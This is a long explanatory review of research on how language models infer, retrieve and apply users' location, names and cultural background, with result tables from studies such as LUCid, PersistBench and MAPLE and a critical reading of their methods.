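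Developers who use a model to grade answers could make leakage worse. Among pairs where people had a clear preference, they chose the personalized answer 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2, as the judge, chose it 67% of the time. Training a model on such a judge's ratings would reward it for including personal details that users did not want.

### Instructions to use personal details only when relevant

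The simplest remedy is to tell the model when to use the information it has about the user. Tests of such instructions cover stored preferences and personal history rather than location alone, so they are indirect evidence about whether the instructions would keep an irrelevant location from affecting the answer.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had models write formal messages, such as a letter to a tax official, for users whose stored preferences included emojis, jokes or a nickname. It then added an instruction to apply only the preferences that suited the task.

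| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied, before | After | Suitable preferences applied, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

The instruction removed much of the misuse and reduced appropriate use only slightly, although DeepSeek still applied two in five unsuitable preferences. The cases were easy to judge, such as whether to use emojis in a letter to a tax official, because Yoon and colleagues deliberately kept only preferences on which three annotators agreed.

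Everyday requests are harder. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. They told four models, including GPT-5, to judge whether each stored preference applied. The models ignored preferences that should have been ignored in 6% to 38% of cases, compared with 86% for people. Asking for a story when the model knows the user's country is probably closer to this case than to the tax letter, because nothing about the request makes the country obviously unsuitable to use.

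*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways in which irrelevant memories about a user can affect a model's answers. One is close to location leakage, in which the model gives a character in a story the user's details, such as an address. Across 18 models, the median failure rate for irrelevant memories was 53%, though GPT-5.2 failed on only 4% of requests. The median is high partly because the researchers searched for requests that caused failures and counted a request as failed if any of three answers failed.

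They also compared instructions on five models. An instruction to ignore all memories unless strictly necessary reduced leakage but also suppressed useful personalization. A more balanced instruction, written by software that learned from the models' failures, told the models to separate directly relevant memories from irrelevant ones. On average, it was a better compromise, mostly because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded well to it.

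The arrangement of the details has a smaller effect. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, grouped the same memories by subject instead of giving them in one list. Their best version reduced leakage between subjects by an average of 8.8% across seven models.

A product can also withhold details that seem irrelevant from the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only memories whose text was similar in meaning to the request. At the strictest setting, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. When another model chose the memories instead, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 31%, and failures to use helpful ones rose from 19% to 27%.

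A filter that selects user details by their similarity to the request is especially likely to drop location. "What is the emergency number?" has little in common with "The user lives in Australia", although the answer depends on it. A request for a story about a kangaroo is much closer in meaning to that sentence but doesn't require the user's location.

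## When context must be inferred from names, writing style or past conversations

People rarely say where they live, but they do mention a local shop or a school holiday. That clue may be in a conversation that ended months before the question it would help answer. A filter that selects past conversations by their similarity to the question is likely to leave that conversation out. *LUCid* tested how often this happens and how much it worsens the answers.

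### How LUCid hides the user's country

LUCid has 1,936 queries, each with the past conversations of a fictional user. The right answer depends on one attribute of that user that the query doesn't state, which may be their location, religion, age group, health, field of work or study, or preferred style. For example, the right answer to "I need recommendations for reliable mobile carriers" depends on the user's country, which comes up only indirectly in an earlier conversation on another subject. One user asks for practice questions for a panel of community leaders from Bengaluru, and later asks which of "our banks" pays the best interest.

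The researchers took conversations from public chat logs and edited some of them to change the attribute, for example by replacing American shops with Nigerian ones. For each query, they chose the relevant conversation least similar to the query and surrounded it with the irrelevant conversations most similar to the query. The longest histories have 500 conversations and about 620,000 tokens. Many products search the history and send only a few results, because sending that much text with every request is expensive.

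### Why a search by similarity misses the clue

The usual search works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each past conversation into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects.
2. It turns the new query into a list in the same way.
3. The software calculates the cosine similarity between the query's list and each conversation's list.
4. It passes the five or ten highest-scoring conversations to the language model.

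Suppose a user in Lagos asks about mobile carriers. A past chat about how phone networks work might score 0.45 for relevance, one about choosing a laptop 0.30, and one about school holidays in Lagos 0.02 (these scores are invented). The chat about school holidays ranks last, although it is the only one that reveals the user's country.

The researchers suggest that the cause lies in how embedding models learn. Contriever, the model they used for most of their searches, trained on pairs of passages from the same document. Its training reduces this quantity:

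loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between a passage and its partner, and the sum covers the partner and a set of passages from other documents. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when partners move closer together and other passages move away. Few documents discuss both mobile carriers and school holidays, so training does little to place those subjects near each other.

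Many tests of chatbot memory don't reveal this weakness. In three of the four older tests the researchers examined, the relevant conversation was more similar to the query than a randomly chosen one in 91% to 99% of cases. The figure was 51% in LUCid and 22% in LUCid-Hard, the 895 queries about location, religion and age.

### What the searches found

With a history of 200 conversations, a search over whole conversations put a relevant one in the top five results for 27% of all queries. On the hard set, it did so for six of 895 queries (0.67%).

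Five conversations picked at random would have included the relevant one about 2.5% of the time. The search did worse than chance because the researchers paired an unusually dissimilar relevant conversation with unusually similar distractors. The result is strong evidence that these searches rank by subject, but it doesn't show how often a real product fails to retrieve a user's country.

Condensing the history into short memory entries before searching helped when the software could return many results. One such system returned the relevant information in its top 30 results for 51% of the hard queries, compared with 1.2% for the search over whole conversations. The information was in its top five results for only 2.1% of the hard queries.

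Some products have another model reread the search results and reorder them. The researchers tested this step on hard queries, using 30 conversations of which one was relevant to each query. GPT-5.4 mini placed the relevant conversation in the top ten for 8% of these queries and Qwen3.5 27B for 13%, while random ordering would do so for 33%. Telling the models to look for useful facts about the user, even in conversations on unrelated subjects, raised the figures to 12% and 35%, so only Qwen3.5 27B did about as well as random ordering.

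### Answers with and without the history

The researchers put all the user's messages from 50 conversations into the prompt to see whether models could use the clue without a search. They compared these answers with ones the models wrote when given no history, only the relevant material, or an explicit statement of the attribute. Qwen3.5 27B, one of the four models tested, judged whether each answer suited the user.

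| Model | No history | Full history | Relevant material only | Attribute stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 46.1% | 49.0% | 74.4% | 95.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.9% | 49.3% | 78.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.4% | 51.4% | 70.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.7% | 57.2% | 80.4% | 96.4% |

Giving the models the full conversation history helped little, except with Gemini. Even a few irrelevant conversations lowered scores. Qwen's fell from 74.4% when it saw only the relevant material to 60.3% with a history of five conversations and 47.5% with 200. Better search would therefore help both by finding the clue and by keeping irrelevant text out of the prompt.

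These averages conceal large differences between attributes. The next table averages the four models.

| Attribute | No history | Relevant material only | Attribute stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 9.8% | 82.6% | 99.7% |
| Religion | 24.7% | 54.7% | 99.7% |
| Health | 74.0% | 83.6% | 99.2% |
| Age group | 66.2% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Field of work or study | 26.2% | 58.4% | 92.6% |
| Preferred style | 39.8% | 76.8% | 93.4% |

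Models did fairly well on queries about age or health without seeing past conversations, because cautious general advice often suits people whatever their age or health. They had no similar general answer for queries that depended on location, and giving them the relevant conversation raised the average score on those by 73 percentage points. Most of this gain would be lost if the search for past conversations almost never found the relevant one.

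Religion was harder to infer from the conversation. One user had mentioned a "neighborhood masjid" (a mosque) before asking for taco ideas, and Gemini suggested avocado in beer batter. The religion scores come from only 91 queries. For these, the judge checked whether the answer conflicted with the religion's likely norms, whereas for location it chose the country the answer fitted best, so an answer that covered several countries counted as a miss.

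Some misses may reflect reasonable doubt about the user's country. A user who praised the *Dictionary of Canadian Biography* and talked about volunteering "here" asked for the best law school in the country. GPT-5.4 mini named Harvard, Yale and Stanford. The conversation suggests Canada, but an American historian could have written much of it. Asking which country the user meant would have been a good reply, but LUCid would not have counted it as a success.

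### What models assumed when they had no history

An appendix to *LUCid* reports that when models had no history, only a small fraction of their answers to location queries fitted a non-Western country. Answers that the judge classed as general often leaned Western too. The researchers had used wording such as "our banks" to signal that the user expected a local answer, but the models tended to give these answers without noting that the location was missing or asking for it.

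A model's defaults don't always match a single country. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* asked models to identify a user's country without any clues. Most answers were "unknown", but when models named a country, it was most often the United States. Qwen3-VL 32B named it 94% of the time. When the models read a measurement from a picture, they mostly used metric units, which are not the American convention, but they gave prices in dollars. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used dollars in every case. The same model could therefore give a user in France temperatures in the right unit but prices in the wrong currency.

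When conversations contained clues such as a postal code or the format of a phone number, the models were better at identifying the country than at using its units. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering closed most of this gap for the larger models. That instruction might also improve the answers in LUCid, but it could lead a model to rely on weak evidence of where the user lives.

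### What a name leads models to assume

A user's name is one such clue, and chatbots often have it. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) report in *Presumed Cultural Identity* that OpenAI found the user's name was the most common single item in ChatGPT's memory. They tested how 900 popular first names, 30 from each of 30 countries, changed the suggestions of four open-weight models, all now old, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo.

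The system prompt said "My name is", followed by the name, and asked for help. The questions concerned food, clothing, and traditions and rituals, such as which dishes to make for a special occasion. Another model judged whether each answer favored a particular country. Its verdicts were 95% accurate on a sample of 300 answers that two people had labeled. Since the models favored some countries even without a name, Pawar and colleagues subtracted that default:

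name effect = share of answers favoring the country with the name − share without it

In Llama, Korean and Russian names raised the share of answers favoring the corresponding country by about 40 to 50 percentage points. Indian and Japanese names also had strong effects. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had weak effects. In Llama and Aya these were negative, so answers favored the corresponding country less often than when the prompt gave no name.

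Averaged over all countries and models, names raised the share of answers that favored the name's country from 7.1% to 12.1% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions and rituals. The effect varied widely by name. "Daisuke" produced 133 answers that favored Japan, while "Nicole", the Canadian name with the strongest association, produced eight that favored Canada.

For names shared by several countries, answers usually favored the same few countries. With "James", 12.2% of answers favored the United States, 5.5% the United Kingdom and 0.6% Canada. With "Maria", 11.5% of answers made Mexican suggestions and 0.8% made Portuguese ones. Part of these shares may come from the models' default when no name is given, but a Canadian called James still gains almost nothing by giving his name.

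The study measures how often models make an assumption, not how often that assumption is wrong or unwelcome. Someone called Daisuke who lives in Osaka may welcome Japanese suggestions. Such assumptions are more likely to be wrong or unwelcome for migrants and their descendants, whose names may suggest a country they have left or never lived in.

### Region and ethnicity in past conversations

Earlier conversations can also change answers that should not depend on the user's background. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed 8,011 real conversations, one at a time, before questions about health, law, politics, benefits and salaries. The questions gave all the relevant facts, including a location in the legal and salary questions.

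Llama 3 70B gave significantly different answers to Black and White users on just under half of the medical questions. Region of birth, region of residence, age and religion were among the categories with the largest effects. In some subjects, these categories affected the answers to at least half of the questions for both Llama and Qwen3 32B. The results can't separate the effects of ethnicity and region well, because most Black participants came from Africa and most participants from Africa were Black.

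In a study of thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Kearney and colleagues found that the largest average salary gap between groups was just over $400 a year. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, repeated much of the test with three other models and a second collection of conversations. Region of birth, region of residence and ethnicity again had the largest effects. But no two groups got different answers to more than two questions in 50, or salary recommendations more than $883 apart.

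Individual conversations changed the recommended salary far more, by up to $20,000. The subject of the earlier conversation, such as a job search or a trip, predicted the advice better than the user's background did. People from different groups tend to discuss different subjects, so the advice can differ between groups even if the model has not identified anyone's group.

Models are poor at identifying a user's ethnicity from one conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to name each user's ethnicity. It scored 68.4 out of 100, below the 73.2 it would have scored by always naming the most common group. Some users in Kearney and colleagues' data may also have stated their identity outright, so part of the effect may be a response to an explicit cue.

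*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of cue to race in the United States. GPT-5.2 identified users as Black in 99.3% of cases when the prompt described them as Black. The rate was 9% to 36% when the cue was a first name common among Black Americans, depending on the list of names, and under 2% when the cue was past conversations.

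Writing style can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't label the user's background. OLMo 2 never labeled a user as Black when the prompt used African American English, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. Telling a model not to guess the user's background might therefore leave much of this effect. These results concern race within one country, so they are only indirect evidence about cues to nationality.

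### Missing a context and assuming one

LUCid and the study of names penalize opposite errors. Every LUCid query has a user attribute that matters, so a model that acts on any hint can score well. Pawar and colleagues count every suggestion based on a name as bias, so a model that ignores names has no measured bias, even if its users would have liked local suggestions. Optimizing a model for only one of these tests could make it more prone to the error that the other penalizes.

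An assistant can also make both errors with the same user. It might suggest Korean dishes to someone called Ji-woo because the name is in its memory, after failing to retrieve a conversation in which Ji-woo discussed moving house in Toronto. The conversation is much stronger evidence, but the assistant has to retrieve it, whereas the product attaches the name to every request.

### When to act on a name and when to ask

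The following example uses invented numbers. A chatbot answers in English and assumes that users live in the United States unless it has evidence otherwise. The name Kenji is 25 times as common among its users in Japan as among its users in the United States, but it has 35 times as many users in the United States. It therefore has 25 users named Kenji in Japan for every 35 in the United States. If 4% of all its users named Kenji live elsewhere, 40% live in Japan and 56% in the United States.

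Suppose the user has also mentioned a price in yen, which users in Japan are 12 times as likely to do as other users. The weights for Japan, the United States and elsewhere become 480, 56 and 4, or about 89%, 10% and 1%. The table shows what happens if the chatbot answers for Japan instead of the United States.

| Out of 100 users | Name only | Name and a price in yen |
|---|---|---|
| Gain a correct answer | 40 | 89 |
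| Lose a correct answer | 56 | 10 |
| Get a wrong answer either way | 4 | 1 |
| Get a wrong answer under the best single guess | 44 | 11 |

If the chatbot has only the name, answering for Japan harms more people than it helps, even though the name is strongly associated with Japan. If it also has the price, answering for Japan helps almost nine people for each one it harms. In general, acting on a cue produces more correct answers when all the available information about the user makes the suggested country more likely than the default.

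Asking the user may still be better than guessing. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for tax questions, that answering a question takes the user 10 seconds. If the chatbot has only the name, its best guess is the United States, which is wrong for 44% of users. Asking saves time if a wrong answer wastes more than about 23 seconds (10 / 0.44). If the chatbot also has the price, the threshold rises to about 91 seconds. In both cases, it should ask before giving tax advice that could waste 10 minutes. It should guess when suggesting dinner if the user can correct a wrong suggestion in 15 seconds.

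This calculation counts every lost answer as equally bad. But an American called Kenji may mind being treated as a foreigner more than a user in Tokyo minds being treated as an American. If the first mistake counted ten times as much as the second, the 10 people harmed in the right-hand column would outweigh the 89 helped. Pawar and colleagues warn that wrong assumptions can leave users feeling alienated, and want models to disclose their assumptions so that users can correct them.

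### Consent and privacy

Some correct inferences may also be unwelcome. In one LUCid conversation, a user describes children practicing surahs (chapters of the Quran) for a school assembly. The user later asks for comfortable clothes for summer exercise, and Gemini's suggestions include sports hijabs, which counts as a success on the test. The user might appreciate the suggestion, or might be disturbed that the model used an earlier remark about the children as evidence of the family's religion.

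*LUCid* uses fictional users partly because religion and health are sensitive. Its ethics statement says it includes these subjects to expose failures, not to encourage their exploitation. Pawar and colleagues used only first names so that nobody could identify the people behind them. These precautions protect the people whose data went into the research but don't determine what a product may infer about its own users.

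A model could use only what people have disclosed and infer nothing further. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized models affect people over time, gave its models questionnaire answers and summaries of past conversations. It told them to use this information without speculating about other attributes. The study therefore can't show how people react to such inferences. It calls this an important gap because the inferences can lead to stereotyping.

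A chatbot can often avoid inferring anything sensitive by asking a narrow question. Before giving an oven temperature, it can ask "Celsius or Fahrenheit?" without knowing the user's nationality, ethnicity or religion. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* focuses on units of measurement because they are relatively safe to adapt, and it warns that broader adaptation can misrepresent people with more than one culture.

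## Training models with information about place

A model can use a stated country only as well as its training allows. A model that has learned little about a place should find new text from there hard to predict, and perplexity measures how hard:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p_i]

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and p_i is the probability the model gave to token i.

### How well models predict text from different places

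Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, compared English tweets posted near airports in 130 countries. The paper gives the number of local populations as both 927 and 974. To keep the subject matter similar everywhere, the researchers built each sample from one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "people" and "money". This produced 86,186 samples of about 3,900 words each.

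They tested OPT and BLOOM models with up to about 3 billion parameters, both families now mainly of historical interest. They standardized the perplexities, so a score of 0 is average and a score of 1 means a sample was one standard deviation harder to predict than average.

| Country | OPT 2.7B | BLOOM 3B |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
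| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

The United States and India were more than two standard deviations apart in perplexity in both the OPT and BLOOM model families, but standardized scores don't show how large the gap is in ordinary perplexity. The two families' rankings of places were similar despite their different training text, and larger models had much the same pattern as smaller ones. Perplexity also varied within countries, with a standard deviation between places of 0.19 in the United Kingdom and 1.96 in Indonesia.

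Dunn and colleagues tried to explain the pattern by each country's population, GDP per person and history of English, and by the amount of international air travel from each place, but none of these factors accounted for it. For instance, English tweets from China were easier to predict than those from India, although English has a much larger official role in India.

The most obvious explanation is that the amount of training text differed by place, but the researchers had no record of those amounts. Some of the difference may also come from the tweets themselves, because people in Malaysia and the Philippines often mix English with other languages, and mixed tweets that passed the language filter would raise the perplexity. The scores also can't separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of unfamiliar local names.

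In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) tested ten models on 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "catalog" and "catalogue". The British form was harder for all ten models to predict in the same context, even when both forms had the same number of tokens.

Nayeem and Rafiei also examined training data. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the matched spellings in six collections used to train base models. In 21 datasets for later training, 76% of the matched spellings and words were American. Asking models for British English made their writing more British but did not always remove the American default. These results concern the form of English, and a model that defaults to American spelling may still know facts about Britain, such as its emergency number.

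The amount of digital text a country has seems to affect how well models know its vocabulary. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models, which generally did best on words from Spain. Scores on yes-or-no questions were most strongly associated with the amount of text, while scores on multiple-choice questions depended more on how closely a country's vocabulary resembles Spain's. The researchers could not inspect the models' training data, so they used text counts as a stand-in.

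### News articles labeled with their origin

More text from a country gives a model more to learn from, but the model also has to learn which country each fact applies to. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether labels on the training text help. They trained models from scratch on English-language news from 18 countries and territories, including the United States, India, Nigeria and Ireland. One version of the articles was labelled with web address, country and continent, and the other had no labels.

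Everything else stayed the same, including the model design and the number of training tokens (41.9 billion). The researchers could then test each model with or without labels in the prompt, which separates the labels' effect during training from their effect when the model answers. The models had 500 million, 1 billion or 3 billion parameters, far fewer than current chatbots have.

### Questions that come in pairs

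The LocalNewsQA test has 18,700 multiple-choice questions about 17 countries. Most name the country, but 1,700 leave it out and have different correct answers in two countries. One of these asks what a news report about full-day kindergarten would probably call the two years of the program. The answer is "JK-SK" for Canada and "Pre-K-K" for the United States.

GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate questions, and software checked the answers against web sources. Three people then reviewed 100 of the final questions and, by majority vote, accepted all 50 that named a country and 46 of the 50 that did not.

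The model sees each ambiguous question twice, once with each country's label. It passes the pair only if both of these are true:

score("JK-SK" | Canada) > score("Pre-K-K" | Canada)

score("Pre-K-K" | United States) > score("JK-SK" | United States)

The score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Mukherjee and colleagues call a pass a "margin switch". A model that prefers "Pre-K-K" regardless of the label would get this question right in a test about the United States but fail the pair. Accuracy for one country therefore does not show whether a model uses the label or has a default that happens to be right.

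The kindergarten question is also flawed because it begins "A province expands", which points to Canada. The model has to overcome that cue to answer for the United States. Some failures may come from wording like this.

### Labels in training and labels at test time

The table gives the share of the 1,700 pairs that each model passed.

| Labels in training | Labels at test time | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
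|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 6.04% | 21.36% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.78% | 24.13% |

The zeros are unavoidable because the two prompts are then identical. Giving the larger model the country at test time raised its switching rate to 21.36%, even without labels in training. Training with labels added another 2.77 percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the context in the prompt, and about three quarters of the pairs still failed with labels at both stages.

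The unlabeled model could switch partly because the test prompt added an explicit cue in ordinary English to the training format. For a question about Sri Lanka, the larger model's prompt included "Answer for Sri Lanka, not a different country." A model can learn to use such a cue from any text.

The prompt for the smaller model stated only that the question was about Sri Lanka, so some of the increase from about 6% to 21% may come from the larger model's firmer instruction rather than its size. Comparisons between models of the same size do not have this problem.

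Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the benefit of training labels grows with size. The benefit rose from 1.74 to 2.77 points but fell from 29% to 13% of the rate with test labels alone. They trained each version only once, and two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models, so a second run would help show whether a difference of 2.77 points is reliable.

Another useful check would be to count the pairs that switched the wrong way, with the American answer for Canada and the Canadian one for the United States. If changing the label only shifted the scores at random, wrong switches would be about as common as right ones. The researchers did test false labels, and accuracy fell as they put the wrong place on more of the questions, which suggests that the labeled models were using the places named in the labels.

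### Why the accuracy gain mixes two effects

*MAPLE* also reports a larger gain of 9.2 percentage points in accuracy on the ambiguous questions for the 3-billion-parameter model. This figure compares a model that had labels in training and at test time with one that had them at neither stage, so it combines the effect of training with the effect of telling the model the country, and most of the gain could come from the prompt.

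Results for other companies' models show that a gain of this size is possible without special training. Adding labels at test time raised Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy by 8.8 points. It switched correctly on 25.3% of pairs, slightly more than the labeled *MAPLE* model. A model can therefore learn to switch without labels in its training data, but such labels may still be useful, since Qwen2.5 3B was trained on much more text than the *MAPLE* model.

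Other models switched less often. Llama 3.2 3B's base model switched on 16.2% of pairs and Qwen3.5 4B's on only 3.6%. When the question already named the country, adding the label lowered accuracy for several models, including by 8.5 points for the tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B.

### Labels made regional text easier to predict

Including labels in training had a larger effect on perplexity. The clearest figures come from an extra pair of 1-billion-parameter models, built to check that the result did not depend on one model design. Perplexity here is calculated only on the article and its title, not the labels.

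| | Labels at test time | No labels at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Trained without labels | 9.85 | 9.97 |

Adding labels at test time to the model trained without them reduced perplexity by only 0.12. Training with labels reduced it by another 0.52. Together, these reductions raised the typical probability of the correct token from about 10.0% to 10.7%.

The model trained with labels did worst when the labels were missing. A chatbot without its user's location would be in the same position, so a developer who trains with labels may also need to train on unlabeled text.

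Mukherjee and colleagues also trained separate models for Africa, America, Asia and Europe. Each predicted news from its own continent better than news from the others. A single global model trained on news from all four continents performed closer to these regional models when it had labels, and it predicted the combined test set better than they did. Labels also let the global models reach a given perplexity with less training.

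### What the web address adds

To find out which label mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues trained models with only some of them. The web address alone gave nearly all the benefit. Country or continent alone helped less, and adding either to the address changed little. They conclude that the address contains most of the geographic information.

Information about place may not be the main reason for the improvement. Only about 43% of the web addresses in the study contained a country code, while the country label always named the country. If place were the main reason, the label should have helped at least as much as the address. An address also identifies the newspaper, and many addresses repeat words from the headline. Both would make an article easier to predict without teaching the model anything about the country.

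These comparisons measured perplexity, so they do not show which label is best for training a model to change its answers to suit the place. Developers usually remove the page's web address, but keeping it would still take almost no effort because it comes with the page.

Labels could not replace missing text. When the researchers left one continent out of training, perplexity rose for that continent and for the combined test set, with or without labels. Leaving out America raised perplexity the least, perhaps because the remaining articles covered many of the same subjects.

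### Chat versions and other tests

Labels still gave an advantage after instruction tuning, but switching became less common. With labels at both stages, the larger model's switching rate was 25.1% before tuning and 13.6% after. (The 25.1% comes from one ordering of the answer options, while the earlier figure of 24.13% is an average of five.) The tuned model also had a different prompt, which may explain some of the fall.

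The tuning data may explain more. Mukherjee and colleagues used Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, and added country labels unrelated to the answers. This could have taught the model to ignore country labels.

They also used six existing tests of geographic and cultural knowledge. The 3-billion-parameter model with labels in both training and testing beat the one without labels by 13.5 points on BLEnD, which covers everyday life in different cultures, by 8.4 on a test of national opinions and by 5.1 on etiquette. These gains again combine the effects of labels in training and at test time. Among 20 other models that received labels only at test time, the largest gains were 5.1 points on BLEnD and 0.4 on national opinions. This suggests that training with labels contributed to the gains on those two tests, although the models differ in many other ways.

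Labels reduced the average distance between the 1-billion-parameter model's answers and the requested country on the World Values Survey map from 6.91 units to 1.42. But the unlabeled model's answers were so far off the map that almost any sensible answer would have been closer. The requested country was among the three nearest to the labeled model's answers for only 3 of 15 countries, the same number expected from random guessing among those 15. The improvement could therefore be mostly a move toward the middle of the map, a problem that also affects cultural prompting.

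### Fine-tuning on survey answers

National surveys are a direct source for teaching a model how people in different countries answer. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tried teaching models this way about the groups each one matched worst. They described 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model 100 times per group how important God is on a scale of 1 to 10. The countries were the United States, China and Slovakia, which was used in place of Poland because the survey wave had no Polish data.

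They measured the mismatch with the normalized Wasserstein distance:

distance = (1/9) × Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|, for k = 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of answers at or below k. The distance is how far the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the people's, divided by the longest possible move. On a scale of 1 to 10, if half a group answers 1, half answers 10 and the model always answers 5, the distance is (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 5) / 9 = 0.5.

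The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune two models, each on the five groups it had done worst on. These groups were all American for Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, and all Chinese for Qwen3 4B, a Chinese model. The training data contained each group's most common answers to about 200 other survey questions, none of them about religion. The table shows how the distance changed, so negative numbers are improvements.

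| Model | Five target groups | Other American groups | Slovak groups | Other Chinese groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, trained on American answers | −16.8% | +6.3% | −10.4% | +50.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on Chinese answers | +13.9% | −13.5% | +1.6% | +27.6% |

All five of Bielik's target groups improved, but 20 of the 23 Chinese groups got worse. Its five worst groups were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterward. The average distance across all 63 groups rose slightly, by about 0.013. The test for harm to the other 58 groups found no significant change, because gains for the Slovak groups offset much of the Chinese groups' losses.

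Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute Bielik's improvement to knowledge of American culture that carried over to a new question. A simpler explanation is that the training raised its answers for everyone. On average, Americans rated the importance of God at 6.7, Slovaks at 6.4 and Chinese respondents at 2.8. Higher answers would therefore improve the fit for the United States and Slovakia and worsen it for China, which is what happened in most groups.

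Qwen's answers for its Chinese targets also rose, away from those of the people it was supposed to imitate. The researchers suggest that earlier training had rewarded respectful answers about religion, but they did not test this. Both models' target answers rose whether the models had trained on American or Chinese data, so the format of the data may matter more than the culture.

A single question cannot separate these explanations. Questions on which Americans usually choose low numbers would help, because a model that had learned to answer like an American would lower its answers to them, while one that had only learned to choose higher numbers would not. Training Bielik on Chinese answers would be another useful check.

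Ziaei trained models on 15 World Values Survey questions and tested them on six others. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 53.0% for Qwen 3.5 9B and from 49.7% to 57.9% for Tulu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. But always giving each question's most common answer, regardless of country, would have scored 52.6%, so the trained Qwen model did barely better than a rule that uses no local knowledge.

Rewarding Qwen for matching the distribution of human answers further narrowed the spread of its answers, to 21% of the human level. Mixing some of an untuned model's answers into Tulu's raised the spread from 51% to 62% of the human level, but for Nigeria it reached only 36%.

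*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trained models to predict the share of people choosing each answer to a survey question. A control replaced the real countries with random ones, and the results indicate that training improved predictions for specific countries.

Training a model on survey answers can also affect its factual answers. In *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), training Llama 3.1 8B on one culture's World Values Survey answers changed its scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and the size of the change depended on the culture and language of the data. A developer who uses survey data to correct a model's values therefore needs to retest its factual accuracy.

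### Models built for one country

Several countries now have models that local developers trained on local languages. Bielik is a Polish example, but on the question about God it matched Chinese groups better than Slovak ones. Qwen3 4B, a Chinese model, matched Chinese groups worst of all. These comparisons again depend on one question, and Slovakia is an imperfect substitute for Poland.

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, of six models built for India and six global ones, including GPT-4o. Most of the models were small, and all are now old. When the prompt named no country, every Indian model was farther from India on the cultural map than the United States was. Asking the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models about 20% closer to India, but the Indian models only 6%.

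They also compared the models with Indian and American opinion on 94 questions where the two countries differ:

tilt = [similarity to India − similarity to the US] / [1 − similarity between India and the US]

Tilt ranges from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian). No model leaned significantly toward India. Sarvam-M, which had come closest to India on the map, scored −0.22.

Part of this tilt may come from overconfident answers. When asked about military rule, 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians called it very bad, while Sarvam-M gave that answer a probability of 98%. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option will often look closer to the country where more people chose that option.

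Four of the Indian models were built from global models, so Agarwal and colleagues could check what local training added. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about customs.

| Global model → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
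| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta's score on Indian customs improved. There were 46 questions about India, so a change of two or three points is about one question. Asking each question 120 times makes the score steadier but does not widen the range of customs the questions cover. Sarvam-M had a larger drop on Indian etiquette, from 61% to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

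Agarwal and colleagues suspect that training data causes Indian models to lean toward the United States. The developers of several of these models translated English instructions into Hindi or other Indian languages, which changes the language without adding much about Indian life. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare translated data with local data. Krutrim, which an Indian company seems to have trained from scratch, also leaned toward the United States.

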